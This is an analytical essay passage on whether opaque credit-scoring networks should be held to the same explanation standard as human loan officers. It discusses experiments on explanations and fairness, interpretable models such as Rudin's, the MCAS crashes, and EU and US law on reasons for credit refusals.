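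A loan officer can easily check an explanation such as "debts of £12,000, including a car loan of £7,000" against the file, where he might see that the applicant paid off the car loan last year. A chart with a long bar beside "debts" doesn't give him any details to check.

### The parole experiment

Few experiments have tested whether explanations make people fairer. Daish and colleagues had 48 American non-experts, half Black and half white, decide whether to grant parole to people with criminal records. The researchers took the cases from COMPAS data on real defendants, which they altered so that sex and race had no connection with criminal history or reoffending.

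Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation supposedly from an AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart supposedly showing how biased the system was against one racial group. The order of these three stages varied. The AI system was fictitious, its recommendations were set to be right exactly half the time, and the charts came from random numbers.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
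|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI advice | n/a | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The charts did not affect overall accuracy, and the small fall in agreement with the AI advice was not statistically significant. People also found the version with charts harder to use. Daish and colleagues' main claim is that the charts improved fairness. The gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates fell by more than half, and the gap between men and women fell by about as much.

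The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt that claim. It is a simple calculation, not one of their results. Someone who decides 8 cases sees only 4 Black and 4 white candidates. Even if she has no bias and is right 60 per cent of the time, luck will usually make her more accurate about one group than the other. The average gap would be about 27 points. With 16 candidates in each group, it would be about 14, because luck evens out over more cases. The measured gaps are no larger than these figures at any stage, so people could have produced the whole improvement without becoming any fairer.

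Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter significantly. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the figures in the table. They could settle the question by giving people the same number of cases at each stage.

They also report that people became better at denying parole when they had the charts. When participants worked alone, an average of 45 per cent of the candidates each one turned down had gone on to reoffend, compared with 63 per cent with the charts. But half of all the candidates reoffended and people were right about 60 per cent of the time, so their denials taken together must have been right more than half the time. The 45 per cent average is probably low because some participants denied parole to only one or two people, so a single mistake changed their percentage a lot.

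The experiment therefore offers little evidence that explanations make decisions fairer. It doesn't rule this out either, because random charts about an imaginary system gave people no useful information about any particular case.

### Keeping the network out of refusals

Buijsman also objects to relying on accuracy alone because people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to correct mistakes in it. A loan applicant may accept every fact in the bank's file and still object to how the bank used them, for example because she thinks a student loan should count less than credit-card debt. She can't make that argument unless she knows that the network treated the two alike, which she can't learn from the bank's overall error rate.

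He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all this, nobody can object to it on grounds of outcomes. He also accepts that researchers cannot yet properly explain such systems. He proposes using these systems for tasks that don't involve making, or closely guiding, the decisions people will want to contest.

One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can explain it entirely from the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each case separately, and a patient went for further tests if either saw a possible cancer. This caught more cancers than the usual two radiologists, with less work.

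A bank could easily copy his third example, a health insurer. The insurer's system pays any claim that scores above a threshold. An employee reviews the rest without seeing the system's advice, and is told only that they are complicated cases that need human attention. If a bank did this, its network could approve loans but never refuse one, and every refused applicant could ask the loan officer who decided the case for his reasons.

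That would spare the bank from having to explain the network's part in a refusal. But the applicant might still want to know why her neighbour got a loan in seconds while she had to convince an officer, and the bank could answer only by explaining how the network reached its decisions. The officer would also soon learn that the network hadn't approved any of the applicants he saw, which could make him suspicious of them before he opened their files. And, as with anyone's account of a decision, the applicant could doubt whether the reasons he gave her were the ones that really moved him.

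## The case for a stricter standard for machines

Someone can accept that loan officers often give false reasons for their decisions and still think that a bank should explain more about its network. Defenders of a stricter standard argue that machines differ from people in relevant ways. For example, engineers can examine a network's internal workings, and a network can fail in ways that no person would.

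Günther and Kasirzadeh begin with the premise, shared by Zerilli and his co-authors in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that important decisions should be as transparent as they reasonably can be. If people can learn more about how a network decides than about how a loan officer does, they have a default reason to do so. Other considerations can outweigh that reason, for instance if acting on it would keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough.

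### A crash that reasons don't explain

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigation found that the aircraft's automated flight-control system, MCAS, relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wings met the air. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

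Günther and Kasirzadeh use the crash to show that an intentional-stance explanation is sometimes not enough. An example is that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. This makes the system sound sensible, but it omits what engineers most need to know, which is that one broken part could cause the false belief. Engineers need an explanation of the design to prevent another crash.

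The MCAS example gives only limited support for a stricter standard. Zerilli already wants deeper explanations when engineers have to repair a malfunction. MCAS was also a conventional system whose design investigators could read, so the crash shows why a design-level explanation is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone can give one for a deep network.

The investigators also looked beyond the reasons people had for acting as they did. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) lists some of the nine contributing factors in their final report, including gaps in the maintenance log and weaknesses in the crew's flying and communication that had already shown up in training. This is close to the kind of explanation that, as far as Zerilli and his co-authors knew, nobody had ever required of a human decision-maker.

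Günther and Kasirzadeh consider a similar objection, that explanations below the level of reasons can suit people as well. For example, some people have a neurological condition that makes them swear involuntarily, and nobody would explain the swearing by a desire to insult. They reply that such explanations are often unavailable for people because neuroscience cannot yet trace most decisions through the brain, whereas engineers can at least try to trace an algorithm's decisions.

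### Easier to inspect and easier to change

Advocates of a stricter standard are right that a bank knows far more about how its network was built than about a loan officer's brain. But this advantage is smaller than it sounds, because having every weight doesn't tell the bank what rules the network learned.

The bank's bigger advantage is that it can experiment on a network. A network may be as hard to understand at first as a loan officer, but it is much easier to investigate. An engineer can run the same application a thousand times, changing one entry each time, or switch off part of the network and then restore it exactly. She can't do that with a loan officer, who would remember the first application.

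Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for other people's, because they can redesign the algorithm. This is persuasive for MCAS, where somebody chose to use one sensor. The engineers who train a credit network choose its data and training procedure, not its rules. They are responsible for those choices and for checking the result, but a bank also chooses and trains its loan officers, so the difference in responsibility is one of degree.

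In a footnote they mention another possible difference but don't develop it. People have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive kinds of transparency. An officer could reasonably refuse a brain scan even if it would reveal why he turned an applicant down, but a network has no right to privacy. That removes an objection to looking inside the network, although the bank still needs a reason to look.

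### Systems that may have no reasons to give

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns systems that work well. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each of them the colour of one pixel. Somewhere inside, it computes a number from four of those pixels:

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

Even if this number decides whether the network reports a dog, nobody can say what belief about dogs it stands for. They call such a network a proper black box, meaning that people have no access to anything that could count as its reasons. Perhaps the network would have given a different answer if the second pixel had been blue, but the same change may make no difference in the next picture. An approximate explanation in ordinary words wouldn't solve the problem, since nobody could check it against the real reason. They conclude that only a design-level explanation is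 possible for these systems.

One difficulty is that Dennett judges the intentional stance by whether it predicts behaviour, and anyone can predict a good dog recogniser's output by assuming that it reports a dog when there is one. The stance fails only when someone asks how the network recognised the dog, or why it made a mistake. A more serious difficulty is that the formula is itself part of a design-level explanation, and would be no more useful to a court than the single-pixel rule that Reed and colleagues mention. If a system has no reasons that people can understand, that seems a better argument for not using it for decisions that require reasons than for publishing its arithmetic.

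The entries on a loan form are easier to understand than pixels, but a network can still combine them into quantities that nobody can name. It is uncertain whether those quantities must remain nameless. Günther and Kasirzadeh themselves describe explainable AI as in its infancy.

### Familiar and unfamiliar failures

Hill is willing to grant that an opaque AI system can explain itself as well as a person can. But he objects that the hidden part of the process may be much more dangerous in an AI system than in a person. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so the processes behind their decisions are stable, much the same from one person to the next, and relatively safe. AI systems change quickly, and they learn from very different data for very different purposes.

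Hill takes his extreme example from writers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI system might follow its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paperclips. We don't expect a person to decide to do that, even though nobody knows exactly how people make decisions. Hill argues that it wouldn't be reassuring if the system could give reasons as good as a person's, because plausible reasons would help to hide the danger. He doesn't claim that the fear is justified.

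He makes the same argument about discrimination. He writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas AI may find new ways to be racist and to hide it. A regulator who checks loan officers knows to compare how they treat men and women, or different ethnic groups. She might never think to check whether a network marks down people who apply late at night.

Hill denies that this is a double standard. He would judge people and machines alike by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. If new kinds of people appeared who were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems, he wouldn't entrust decisions to them either. If there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it changed as slowly as people do and had proved as predictable over a long time, the difference might disappear.

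But he offers no measurements, and a bank's network may do better on his test than he suggests. While its weights stay fixed, it can give the same application the same score every time and in every branch, whereas a loan officer may judge the same application differently at different times of day. Calling human lending decisions safe is also generous, given how much discrimination there has been. However, there is a long record of how human lenders go wrong, which a new network lacks.

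The bank could build that record by testing the network thoroughly and not changing it. So Hill gives a good reason to demand more evidence about unfamiliar systems, but under his own conditions some of that evidence could come from long experience instead of explanations.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

If a loan officer tells an applicant that her debts are too high, then approves someone with the same debts and income the next day, his colleagues can call him inconsistent. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that this makes human reasons more trustworthy than they look. People who give a reason commit themselves to thinking and acting as someone with that reason would. They learn to keep such commitments as they grow up, and others criticise them when they don't. A reason that was false of one decision can therefore become true of later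 ones. Follow-ups to experiments in which people defended choices they had not made give this some support.

He contrasts people with a black box that predicts reoffending and a second program that explains its predictions. Suppose the black box relies on ethnicity, but the second program gives age as the reason, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. As in Zerilli's example of age and race, the explanation may predict well but will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because the second program has no influence on the first. A judge who cited age, by contrast, would be under pressure to start deciding by age.

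Peters thinks there is a good reason the explanation has no such influence. If a simple explanation dictated the decisions, the bank could drop the black box and use the explanation alone, but it would lose the accuracy it wanted the black box for.

He also defends expert intuition. A doctor may learn a rule deliberately, practise it until she no longer has to think about it, and eventually forget the reasons for it. Her judgement is opaque even to her, but it came from reasons that other people had examined. He admits that prejudices can become habits in the same way.

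This does little for an applicant who has just been refused. Peters accepts that a commitment can't change what caused a past decision. Suppose the officer refused her because he disliked her manner, but told her the reason was her debts. He may then become stricter about everyone's debts, but that won't help her get a loan.

The commitment also depends on somebody checking. Peters argues that people are rarely accused of inconsistency, so their reasons must be fairly reliable. In a bank, though, such accusations may be rare because applicants never see one another's files. Peters thinks the commitment has the strongest effect where colleagues give regular feedback, as in medicine and the courts. When he wrote, he knew of no study testing whether human or machine explanations better predicted decisions.

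### Training a machine to keep its word

Peters assumes that one program decides and another explains. A language model can do both, and engineers could try to train it to act on its stated reasons. Suppose it refuses an applicant, and its stated reason is that her debts exceed 40 per cent of her income. The engineers could show it other applications, some identical to hers except for lower debts and some with equally high debts, and reward it when its decisions matched what that reason implies. The model could adapt by changing its decisions or its reasons, and either change would make the reasons a better guide to what it does.

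That would answer much of Peters's objection, because the reasons and the decisions would no longer be independent. The model might become somewhat less accurate if its reasons were too simple, though the engineers could reward accuracy as well.

The training might still fail in cases it did not cover. A model that cited credit history but relied on age could pass if the training covered only typical cases. The model also would not be bound by a particular promise, as a loan officer is when he remembers what he told an applicant last week. The bank would have to keep a record of its reasons, check new decisions against them, and repeat this each time it retrained the model.

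The bank itself could promise to reconsider any refusal whose stated reason had not counted against similar applicants, and to publish how often that happened. The applicant could hold the bank to this promise whether a network or an officer had refused her.

### Why not use a model people can read?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people shouldn't attach explanations to black boxes at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes the usual explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were completely faithful and people could understand it, the bank could use it in place of the original. An imitation that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them. Even an imitation that always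 agreed might base its answers on different entries on the form.

Rudin would make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read directly. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

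A person could have made up these rules, but an algorithm found them by searching for the list with the lowest total of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A list of five rules that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases scores 0.25, while a list of three that is wrong in 21 per cent scores 0.24, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list.

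This comparison has little bearing on deep networks. COMPAS is secret, but experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. She shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret and complicated program.

People who can read a model can also see what it leaves out. Many judges may not know that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime. A loan officer who could read the bank's model would know whether to make a separate allowance for an applicant's new job.

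### A short explanation can still be true

Rudin's argument about fidelity conflates incomplete explanations with false ones. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because her debts were 45 per cent of her income, and that it would have approved her at 35 per cent if nothing else had changed. This explanation leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it may be true. The one case in ten that troubles Rudin is different because the imitation gives the wrong answer.

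Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge an account of a model partly by how accurately it describes the model and partly by how relevant it is to a particular audience. An engineer and a loan applicant can therefore need different accounts of the same network, both of them accurate. But a short account may leave out something essential. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls this the approximation dilemma, in which an explanation must be simple enough for its audience but still represent the model.

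A faithful explanation doesn't have to equal the model, but Rudin is right that somebody has to check it. With a readable model, the bank can compare its letter with the rules. With a black box, it has to run many more applications through the model or investigate the network's internals, and it may still miss the cases where the letter is false.

### What a readable model costs in a bank

Rudin calls it a myth that people always have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. Her best evidence comes from a 2018 competition held by the American credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and one she helped build won a prize. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes that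 model, suggests that many other uses in finance may not need a black box either, but leaves the question open.

*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) also found that a basic scorecard did surprisingly well against more advanced methods, which it attributes to simple data and careful preparation by hand. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018), which draws on work at the Spanish bank BBVA, is less optimistic about logistic regression, a widely used method that adds up weighted entries to estimate the chance of default. The method can lose accuracy by missing patterns that don't follow a straight line, such as debts that hardly matter up to a certain level and then become dangerous. An analyst can add such a pattern by hand, but only if she knows about it.

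Additive models can learn these patterns themselves by fitting a separate curve to each entry and adding up the results. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, while boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, generally do better than deep networks. A bank that uses a deep network on a form with about two dozen entries may therefore get a model that is neither readable nor the most accurate available.

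Readable models may still perform slightly worse. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tables designed to be readable. The network beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets and performed as well as or slightly worse than XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. So the older readable models had not performed as well as a readable model can.

The bank would also have to do some work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, no method was reliably the best, and methods that aim for very short models took much longer to train. They didn't compare these methods with black boxes. However, they cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

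Some models described as interpretable are hard to understand in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models that also combine entries in pairs often learn such irregular shapes that nobody can interpret them or check them against what experts know. He limited each pair to one simple shape. On six datasets, his models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. That small loss of accuracy seems acceptable for a model that staff can check.

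They do have to check it. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes readable rules for uses such as credit screening, warns that the rules may reflect bias or faults in the measurements.

### Pictures and text

Deep networks have a much clearer advantage with pictures. Rudin describes a network she helped develop that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might match the head to one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat to another, then add up the weighted similarities to reach its answer. These comparisons are part of the calculation, so nobody has to invent an explanation afterwards. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from.

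This is her own team's result, and only the last stage of the deep network, where the comparisons happen, is readable. The earlier layers are still opaque. A user can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched their shape, their colour or the leaves behind them.

Rudin has no interpretable equivalent of a language model that reads a loan application and decides on it. Her closest work is on New York's electrical grid, where the records included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by reading the results, which exposed false assumptions and errors in the data.

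A bank could borrow this approach by using a language model to pick out the facts in an applicant's letter and a readable model to make the decision from those facts. The applicant could correct a wrong fact, but she might not find out that the language model had left out an important one.

### Many good models

Readable models are often accurate, and Rudin suspects this is because limited data usually fit many different models almost equally well. If there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple. This reasoning doesn't prove that the bank will find one.

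An uncomfortable consequence, which she recognises, is that a small change in the data can lead an algorithm to a completely different model that is just as accurate. The two models may disagree about the same applicant. This supports Hill's worry that AI is unstable, and it applies to readable models too. But if the bank has to choose between readable models, people can at least see what it chose.

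Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule, requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task. The weaker rule seems better for lending, because the evidence that readable models are as accurate is good but not conclusive. It would make the bank try a readable model before claiming it needed a black box.

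### One error, many decisions

Less than five months after the Lion Air crash, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and leading to the grounding of the whole fleet, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. Every aircraft of the same model can have the same fault, whereas a pilot's mistake affects only one flight.

Software can spread an error even more widely. Rudin writes that Google used a private company's model to report air quality during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars.

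In lending, a shared model could turn a mistake at one bank into a mistake at all of them. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes were independent, all five would refuse only about one good applicant in three million. If the banks all bought the same model, they would all refuse the same one in 20, even though no bank had become less accurate. Loan officers share some prejudices, so their real figure would lie somewhere in between.

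The comparison by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues with a supreme court is weak here. A supreme court normally publishes its reasoning, so lawyers can attack it, whereas an error in a bank's model may go unnoticed for years. Their view that the standard should depend on the stakes is stronger. It implies that a model that scores millions of people should meet a stricter standard than an officer who sees a few hundred, because the model affects more people, not because it is a machine.

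Scale also makes a stricter standard cheaper to meet per decision. If a bank spends £1 million investigating a network that scores two million applications, the cost is 50p each. The same investigation of an officer who decides 500 cases would cost £2,000 per case, and the bank would learn nothing about his colleagues. The bank should spend the money on examining the model as a whole, preferably before using it, rather than on writing longer letters to applicants. Each applicant sees only her own letter, so she can't tell whether thousands of others contain the same mistake.

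## What the law requires of human and automated deciders

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) surveyed American law and found no general duty to explain a decision. Whether people have to give reasons depends on what they are deciding, who might put pressure on them, how much of a burden explaining would be and, to some degree, historical accident.

A judge must explain a criminal sentence, so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake, but can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation. A government agency must explain a new policy in public, but when it applies the policy to one person, courts usually presume it decided correctly. Nobody can make a jury say why it believed a witness. One justification is that jurors who had to answer to the public might choose a popular verdict over a correct one. Another is that challenges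 to their reasoning would overload the courts.

When people have to give reasons, they generally have to give grounds that someone else can review. An appeal court can check whether the facts and the law support a sentence, but it can't check what the judge was thinking before he wrote his reasons. Discrimination law comes closer to the mental process, because a complainant usually has to produce evidence of intentional bias before the other side must explain itself. But statistics are sometimes enough to shift the burden, for example in employment and housing.

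Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that a legal explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Answering these questions doesn't require tracing signals through a person's neurons or through a computer.

### Refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, even a private lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low. The reasons must be ones that actually counted in the decision, though the lender doesn't have to say how or why they counted against her.

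This duty is the same whether a loan officer or a network makes the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a circular that a lender must still meet it even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. The Bureau can withdraw a circular, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

The bank would therefore satisfy the law by giving the refused applicant accurate reasons. If a network made the decision, the bank might use input attribution to identify those reasons, and it would not need a mechanistic account. "Length of credit history" could be a complete answer even if she did not know how long a history the bank wanted.

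### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone if the effects are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, part of the preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, and lawyers argued for years about whether that right existed.

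In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

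An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should hand over its formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. A formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

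If the loan applicant lived in the EU, the bank could not satisfy this ruling by sending her the network's weights or a full mechanistic account. Stated reasons would satisfy it only if they were faithful, because the bank must describe what it actually did. It is doubtful whether an input attribution alone would be enough, because it doesn't usually show how changing an entry would affect the decision. A statement such as "We would have approved you with debts of £8,000 instead of £12,000" comes closer to what the Court suggested.

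Such a sentence won't always show someone how to get a different decision. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. Learning that she would have passed if she were ten years older wouldn't get her the phone contract, but it would give her something to contest.

The ruling gives CK less help in checking whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to check that the decision was really based on the information she received, because otherwise a company could give false information. The Court did not expressly give her that right. If a company says that the relevant material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. This procedure is a good remedy for secrecy, but it does not make a complex system easier to understand.

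Adding a loan officer who merely signs off on a credit score probably wouldn't exempt a bank from these rules. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk AI system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AI that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body.

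It is less clear when this right begins. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces part of the amended text, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to the August date. However, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules for classifying systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027.

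So the right seems to have applied since August, even though the rules defining the category it covers do not apply yet. An applicant could argue that credit scoring is already on the Act's list, and a bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the end of 2027. Until a court or the legislature settles this, the applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

The bank's stated reasons could satisfy Article 86 if the bank also explained what part the network played. For example, it might write that an officer followed the network's score when making the decision, and that the applicant's debts were the main reason for the decision.

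### Where the law treats machines differently

None of these rules requires a mechanistic account of a machine's decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended in 2017 that AI systems should, for now, be held to a standard of explanation similar to the one for people. The law on credit is close to that in what it requires an explanation to contain.

The GDPR still has a double standard, because Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 apply only when a machine decides. If a loan officer read the applicant's file and refused her on his own judgement, these articles would give her no right to his reasons and no right to avoid being judged by a person. American credit law doesn't have this double standard, since the lender owes her the same notice whether a person or a machine decides. Whether the European double standard is fair depends on the arguments about holding machines to the same standard as people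 or a stricter one.

Italian administrative law may go further. Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, writes that if an AI system determines the content of an official decision, the logical and legal reasoning it followed must remain identifiable. Read literally, this is a requirement that no one could verify a human official had met. But Iorio derives it from the transparency that Italian law already requires of public bodies, so a proper statement of grounds might satisfy it, and it would not apply to a private bank.

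The same legal wording can also be stricter for a machine in practice, because people can rerun a network's decision but not a loan officer's. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest testing a simple rule that is supposed to explain the network's decision by making small changes to the application and checking whether the rule and the network still agree. If the bank tried 100 variations and the two agreed on 93, a regulator could decide whether that was good enough.

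But the bank has to prepare for this test. An officer can try to remember why he refused someone, but engineers have to arrange for a network's decisions to be recorded. If the bank retrains the network every month, it must keep the version that made the decision and the original application. It may also need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, because without that data it can't tell whether the network uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity.

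Doshi-Velez and colleagues also see no need to protect a machine from questions the way the law protects a jury, because social pressure doesn't affect machines.

### Reasons that change the person who gives them

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue that a right to an explanation borrows a legal practice that works mainly because of its effect on human decision-makers. People who have to give reasons take more care, partly because they worry about what their colleagues or an appeal court will think. Giving reasons helps others challenge the decision and shows respect for them as people who can judge an argument. It also strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily when they know the grounds for it.

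Requiring a bank to send the applicant an explanation does not make its network more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think the explanation won't help the applicant much with a challenge either, because the usual methods give only a rough clue that an expert has to interpret. The bank may also prefer to keep the explanation vague, since the applicant wants to use it to change the result. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also doubt that a machine can show respect for anyone's autonomy, though they leave that question to philosophers. They think machine explanations are good only at strengthening authority, which worries them because language models can write convincing explanations even for wrong answers.

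Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are right about the network, but they dismiss the effect on the people around it too quickly. A manager who knows that every refusal letter must name the real reasons has a motive to remove an entry she would be embarrassed to see in a letter. They mention this possibility and say the effect is probably small, but they offer no evidence.

CK's case gives some support to both sides. The information she received revealed a contradiction that she could take to court. But few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as she did. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told her enough, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still working out what the company had to tell her.

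### Justifying the whole system in public

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk proposes a different kind of explanation for algorithms that governments use. She accepts that telling people what to change can help them get the result they want. But it also gives the authority power over them, because officials or their software choose which change to mention, and the people affected can't judge whether it makes sense. Parents might have to move house because a child-protection system's explanation implied that they would otherwise lose their child. A loan applicant has more freedom to ignore the advice, at least if other banks use different models.

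Pamuk doesn't think publishing technical details solves the problem, because it mostly helps experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania shared much of the data and methodology behind a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and she complains that officials have not publicly defended the value judgements in its design.

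She wants the people responsible for a system to give what she calls a system-level justification. They would have to defend what they designed it to achieve, how well it does that, and how it affects different groups. Her clearest example is the formula the British government used to award A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. These grades decide many university places, and the formula relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

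An explanation given to one of those students might have told her that she needed a higher class rank. The public learned more from hearing that officials had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and which schools had lost out as a result. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. Pamuk says the formula had broken no law, so a court that only checked its legality would have found nothing wrong. But students already knew their grades were lower than they had expected, and could easily compare them with their friends'. People refused a loan rarely know how the bank treated other applicants, so they would depend much more on what it published.

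A bank could explain, for instance, how many good customers it is willing to turn away to avoid one bad loan. Suppose it refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is 10 per cent or more. If the estimates are accurate, about nine in ten of the people at that limit would have repaid. Managers chose the limit, and a rejection letter is unlikely to mention it.

Voters can't dismiss a bank's managers, though, so a regulator or legislature would have to demand the justification. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) covers private companies as well as governments. Where nobody can explain individual decisions, it suggests that organisations publish stable principles on what the system is for and what it will not do. It also suggests that they send short, plain letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

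Abiri is right to keep the letters, because a bank could defend its lending policy in public and still mistakenly count a car loan that an applicant paid off last year. She would need an explanation of her own case to discover the mistake.

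## How accurately people report their own reasons

The dispute so far has assumed that loan officers often can't say what moved them. The evidence for this comes from psychology experiments, and the best-known ones didn't involve lending. To show that someone is confabulating, a researcher has to know the real cause of a choice without relying on what the person says. She can look for an influence that people don't mention, or trick them into explaining a choice they never made. More recently, researchers have inferred what matters to someone from a long series of choices and compared that with what the person reports.

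### Identical stockings

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. A similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also found a preference for whatever was on the right.

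According to Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the shoppers instead mentioned features such as softness or colour. A shopper who said "brightness" could have gone wrong in three ways. Position may have made the last pair look brighter to her, in which case she gave her real reason and was mistaken only about the stockings. She may have taken the question as a request to justify her choice, and named a feature that generally makes stockings good. Or position may have influenced her choice directly, and she sincerely came up with brightness afterwards, which would be confabulation. Bortolotti thinks confabulation is the most plausible reading, but doesn't rule out the others.

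The survey also can't show which individuals were wrong about their own reasons, because about 13 of the 52 would have picked the pair on the right even with no bias.

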